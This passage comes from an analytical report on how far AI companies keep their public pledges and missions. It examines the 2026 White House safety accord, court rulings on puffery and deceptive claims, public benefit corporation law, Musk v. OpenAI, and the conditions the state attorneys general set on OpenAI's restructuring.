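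Companies have a mixed record on the specific pledges in this list, so precision does not seem to guarantee that a company will keep its word. Precision mostly helps others check whether it did. Companies tended to keep specific promises when the task was finite and took little effort, such as writing a document. They were more likely to revise or reinterpret promises to give up computing power or time, which become more valuable as competition increases. Google fits this pattern because it dropped its list of forbidden AI applications, while Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is the main exception.

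These cases can't show how often AI companies keep their promises, because there are few of them and people remember them because something went wrong or a company did something brave. For a pledge with a deadline, the Seoul figure of 60% is a better starting point because it covers every company that signed.

### The accord of September 2026

The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a new set of promises with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super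 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the White House has also considered making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, with no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews.

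Hiring an auditor is cheap and quick, so most of the six should manage it. The lack of a formal penalty may also matter less than it seems, because the government has already shown with Anthropic what it can do to a company that displeases it. 85% seems a reasonable estimate of each company's chance of meeting the deadline. If those chances were independent, the chance that all six meet it would be only 38% (0.85⁶). The true figure is probably higher, since the companies face the same pressure and none will want to be the only one to miss the deadline.

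Meeting the deadline will be weak evidence about some of the companies. Anthropic's safety framework already provided for an outside review about once a year, so hiring an auditor changes little there. SpaceX is a better test, because in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The auditors will also start work a month before the minimum standards are due. To score the accord fairly, outsiders should decide now what will count as keeping it. At the least, each company should name its auditor and say which models and records the auditor can see and whether the auditor can publish its findings. A company that has announced nothing by 31 December shouldn't be assumed to have kept the accord, since many emissions targets disappeared without an announcement.

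## How courts and regulators treat mission language

The White House accord carries no penalty for a company that misses its deadlines, but some corporate statements do have legal consequences. American judges often decide whether anyone could reasonably have relied on what a company wrote about itself. Their decisions help forecasters because a company that could lose money or control by acting against a statement has more reason to follow it than one that risks only criticism.

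### Puffery

Courts dismiss a statement as puffery if they find it too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In securities law, the question usually comes up when a company's share price falls and investors accuse it of misleading them. The investors must show that the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the total mix of information available. This is close to asking whether a company would be much more likely to make the statement if it were true than if it were false.

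Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer maker, had reason to promote its ethics after investigators working for it impersonated directors and journalists in 2006 to get their phone records. HP revised its code of conduct, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly endorsed the company's high standards. Hurd resigned in August 2010 after an internal inquiry found inaccurate expense reports that had concealed his relationship with a contractor. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued, arguing that HP had misled investors by praising its standards while its chief executive was violating them.

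In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the investors' claim because they had not adequately alleged a material false statement or a misleading omission (The D&O Diary, 2017). The judges treated HP's code of ethics as aspirational because it described how staff ought to behave and did not promise that they always would. Federal rules also require listed companies to disclose their codes of ethics, so if publishing a code guaranteed compliance, almost any misconduct by an executive would become securities fraud.

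The Second Circuit's *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019) concerned misconduct in a large part of a health insurer's business. Cigna had bought a company that sold Medicare plans, which are publicly funded insurance for older Americans. Cigna stressed integrity and compliance with the law in its code of ethics, and told investors in its annual reports that it had policies for meeting Medicare's rules. In January 2016 the regulator barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of widespread failures, and its shares fell. The judges called the statements in the code "a textbook example of puffery". They found the annual reports too tentative and generic to count as assurances, because Cigna had emphasised how complicated and changeable the rules were.

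Both courts decided only that investors should not have relied on the company's code. Neither found that the company had lived up to it, so a company's win in such a case is not evidence that it behaved well. These decisions also give company lawyers a reason to prefer vague language, which is safer in court than a precise claim.

Prager University, a conservative media organisation, accused YouTube of false advertising for restricting some of the organisation's videos despite a stated mission to "give people a voice". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2018) found this and similar statements to be puffery because YouTube had made no "concrete and measurable guarantees", so nobody could prove the statements false. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2020. "Benefit all of humanity" is at least as hard to measure as giving people a voice, so courts would probably treat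 AI companies' missions as puffery too.

A company can still face investor claims over its code of conduct. Signet, a chain of jewellers, said in its code that it made employment decisions solely on merit and disciplined staff for misconduct, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings*. Women who worked there had accused managers of demanding sex in return for promotion. In *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig* (2019), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss the investors' claims about the code, even though Signet cited the *Cigna* decision. Signet later settled for $240 million, as Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen report. The code accounts for only part of that sum, because the investors had also accused Signet of misleading them about its customer loans.

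Signet's statement about merit was easier to test than Cigna's statement, because denying someone a promotion for refusing a manager's sexual advances contradicts it. The context also mattered because investors knew about the women's allegations, and a general statement can become important when a company uses it to calm a specific worry.

### Claims precise enough to be false

Consumer law covers many of the statements companies make to their users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone or that a share price fell. Fernway, the imaginary map company, might make four statements about its users' privacy.

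| Fernway's statement | What would show it to be false | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "We put people first." | Nothing definite | Puffery |
| "We care deeply about your privacy." | Very little, short of open contempt for users | Usually puffery |
| "We delete travel records after 30 days." | A record from day 31 | A factual claim, deceptive if untrue |
| "We will never sell your travel records." | A sale | Deceptive if Fernway sells them while users still rely on the promise |

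The last statement is a pledge, which makes it harder to challenge as fraud than the third. In ordinary fraud law, a broken promise is fraudulent only if the speaker never meant to keep it, so a company that made a sincere promise and changed its mind five years later has not committed fraud. This rule favors companies whose intentions drift, and outsiders can rarely prove what an executive intended when the promise was made.

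Consumer regulators have partly closed this gap. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, told customers it would not rent out their personal information without their consent. In 2003 it started renting the information to marketers, then edited its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected to the original breach and to Gateway applying the new policy to people who had given their details under the old one. In a 2004 settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed not to make such changes retroactively without customers' consent. So editing a promise doesn't always release a company from the earlier version, at least where identifiable people acted on it.

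New Mexico's cases against Meta show how expensive precise statements can become, because jurors counted violations that arose from particular claims about data and safety. OpenAI's promise not to sell ChatGPT users' conversations to advertisers is a claim of this kind, but its mission is not.

### "Don't be evil" as a contract

Three engineers Google had fired tried another way of giving its motto legal force. Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke had protested in 2019 against Google's software trial with US Customs and Border Protection, an agency that was separating families who sought asylum. Google said it fired them for looking at information outside the scope of their jobs, while they said the information was open to all employees. They sued in a California state court in November 2021.

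According to ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don’t be evil' code*, they argued that the code of conduct was part of their employment contract, so "Don't be evil" was a duty and Google had punished them for carrying it out. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said that juries have to interpret all sorts of contract terms and that the motto was "not so 'out there' as to be unenforceable".

This argument is stronger than it may sound, because contracts often require "reasonable" efforts or "good faith", and juries can apply those terms. Employees also have a stronger claim to rely on a code than investors do, because their employer expects them to obey it, and Google's ends with an instruction to speak up. But the engineers would still have had to persuade a jury that Google meant to bind itself by the motto, and that they lost their jobs because of the motto, not their handling of documents.

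In March 2022 Google settled with six current and former employees who had a related case before federal labour officials, and the deal also ended the contract suit before a jury heard it, according to O'Brien in *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*. The terms are secret. Dave and Love reported for Reuters that the labour hearings had stalled over whether officials could force Google's legal chief to testify, and that Burgess described her clients as emotionally exhausted. Either side might therefore have settled for reasons unrelated to the motto, and whether "don't be evil" can be a contractual duty remains unresolved.

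### Who can enforce a public benefit

A public benefit corporation states its purpose in its charter, so a court can't dismiss it as advertising, but directors are unlikely to lose a lawsuit over it. The Delaware Code requires them to balance profit, the interests of affected people and the stated benefit. They satisfy that duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

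The code also provides that directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by an AI system might sue the developer for negligence, but not for failing to pursue its mission.

Only shareholders can sue over the mission, and the stake they need depends on whether the company is listed. While OpenAI is private, they need 2% of its shares, worth about $17 billion at its valuation of $852 billion. That limits the right mainly to the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, a few other large investors and groups of employees, and most of them gain when profit comes first. If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold falls to $2 million, which a university endowment or a group of campaigners could afford. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so the lower threshold already applies to it.

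A lower threshold makes it easier to bring a case but doesn't improve the chances of winning. Shareholders may also lack the information they need to sue, because the company has to report to them on its public benefit only every two years, and the code doesn't require it to publish the report or use an outside standard. Since 2020, shareholders have also been able to remove the public benefit from the charter with a simple majority of the votes, unless the charter requires more.

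### Musk v. OpenAI

Charities face stricter rules. The law requires the trustees of a charitable trust to use its assets for the charitable purpose they were given for. The beneficiaries may be everyone in the country, or in OpenAI's case all of humanity, and they can't all go to court, so state attorneys general oversee charitable assets on the public's behalf. Donors usually can't sue merely because they dislike what a charity has become, though courts sometimes let someone with a special interest sue.

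Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, brought such a case in August 2024. He alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, claiming that Altman and Brockman had unfairly profited from his contributions, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure. He also sought Altman's removal from the board, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (AP, 2026).

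OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew that, and that he sued because he couldn't control the company. It also argued that his donations came without conditions (The Decoder, 2026). Musk's rival company, xAI, gave him an obvious commercial motive, but that doesn't make his claim wrong. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the restructuring to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

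The outcome depended on whether Musk's claim for breach of charitable trust had arisen, and whether he should have known of it, before August 2021, because he had three years to sue. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to end the case on this ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

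On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form.

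Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The jurors didn't decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether anyone had breached it. They made no finding about most of Musk's stories, though OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had found them to be "just that: stories, not facts". Molo believes he would have won on the charitable trust, while Goldman quotes a colleague who said during the trial that most legal analysts thought Musk's case weak.

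The verdict is therefore very weak evidence of how OpenAI will behave. A jury that thought Musk had waited too long to sue would have reached the same verdict whether OpenAI had kept its mission or abandoned it. Even if the jury had gone on to the next question and sided with OpenAI, that would have been weak evidence too, because the jurors might have decided that Musk's donations carried no binding conditions without considering OpenAI's later conduct.

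Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, saying the verdict set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported this one that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". If Musk won the appeal, it would most likely lead to another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

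Time limits make it hard to sue over mission drift that happens in many small steps. A donor who sues after the first step will seem to have little to complain about, but one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline. Attorneys general have more time. California, for example, gives its own ten years to bring cases over charitable assets.

### What the attorneys general obtained

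The attorneys general had already done more to shape OpenAI than Musk's lawsuit did. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, *Arizona State Law Journal*, 2026) describes an open letter of April 2025 that urged the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to block the company's plan to end the nonprofit's control. Three Nobel laureates signed it. Musk had also relied on the two officials. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) recalled his argument that it "may never obtain" their approval and that the judge should stop the restructuring without it, which she refused to do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's suit and negotiated with OpenAI directly.

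In October 2025 Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose a revised plan. OpenAI accepted these conditions, among others:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
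- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Most of these commitments are specific enough that an outsider could tell if they were broken. The safety rule is also much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, because it forbids them to weigh safety against profit. OpenAI's retreat from its first plan is the clearest case of a charitable purpose changing what an AI company did.

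The conditions are weaker in practice than on paper, though. Only two of the foundation's directors are from outside the company's board, the minimum the agreement requires. The committee might never use its power to halt a release. Members of the public who think OpenAI has broken a condition can only complain to the attorneys general, who are elected politicians with many other duties and far less technical knowledge than OpenAI.

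The officials also had this leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic and xAI did not, so no attorney general had charitable assets to protect when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause or xAI gave up its benefit corporation status.

### Whether legal structure changes conduct

Lévesque concludes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all "move to the beat of the market", despite their different legal structures. Google is an ordinary for-profit company, OpenAI has had three structures, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust that helps choose its board. If the law binds some of them more tightly than others, their conduct ought to differ. One reason they follow the market is the cost of AI, because a company that spends more than it earns has to keep its investors happy. Lévesque cites documents for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company disclosed an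 operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, offers a more detailed explanation. It starts from Hart and Zingales's argument that a listed company can drift even if its shareholders have scruples. Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price and plans to raise profits by polluting a river. Each shareholder would give up $30 a share to prevent this if the decision were theirs alone. But a shareholder who feels responsible for only a fraction r of the outcome will sell if

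10 > 30 × r, which means r < 1/3.

When a company has thousands of shareholders, each feels little responsibility for the outcome, so they all sell. Managers who foresee this may pollute the river themselves to keep the share price too high for a bidder.

Hart and Zingales's remedies take power away from shareholders, for instance through a board that shareholders can't replace or shares with extra votes. Google's founders hold such shares, but the company still dropped its list of forbidden AI applications.

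The *Harvard Law Review* analysis argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened shareholders but left themselves exposed to "superstakeholders", meaning staff and business partners with a large stake in future profits. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees forced the nonprofit's board to take Altman back in 2023, although neither had a vote on it. The analysis predicts that both companies will probably drift towards maximising profit, because AI developers depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on the computers of a few technology giants. The prediction fits OpenAI well, but Anthropic staff who joined for the mission could also use their power to resist that drift.

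Weiss is sceptical about each part of these structures. Outside directors with no financial stake may give way rather than let the company fail, and they may know too little to recognise a dangerous decision. Caps on profit don't restrain an investor that expects to gain in other ways. In its 2025 restructuring, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and no cap on the profit from Microsoft's shares would have limited that revenue. Weiss argues that caps may even discourage caution, because owners with little to gain from a company's later success have less reason to accept lower profits now for the sake of safety.

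Weiss points out that directors of ordinary Delaware companies can already put safety first if they can plausibly say that it will be profitable in the long run. If so, Anthropic didn't need to be a public benefit corporation to refuse the Pentagon, because an ordinary board could have defended the refusal as a way to keep researchers and customers.

That refusal still counts against Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve every tension in favour of money, because Anthropic expected to lose government business and went ahead. But it isn't good evidence that the structure matters, because OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, with a nonprofit above it, and it accepted terms much like Google's. Three companies are too few to separate the effect of a legal form from that of the founders who chose it. Showing that a structure matters would require a trust or foundation to overrule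 a company's management on something expensive and make the decision last, which OpenAI's board tried and failed to do in 2023.

Lévesque and Weiss draw different lessons. Weiss worries that unusual structures will scare off the capital and talent that responsible developers need, and advises policymakers to look at who actually holds power before they defend or require any particular form. Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, a summary of the same report, focuses on what advocates can do with existing rules. Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to open new routes for shareholder activism and bring stricter accountability under securities law.

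Shareholder proposals and securities lawsuits are limited ways to hold a company to its mission. Companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement opposed every shareholder proposal about carrying it out. Securities law compensates investors who lose money because a company misled them. If a listed AI company quietly put profit before its mission and its share price rose, its shareholders would have no loss to sue over.
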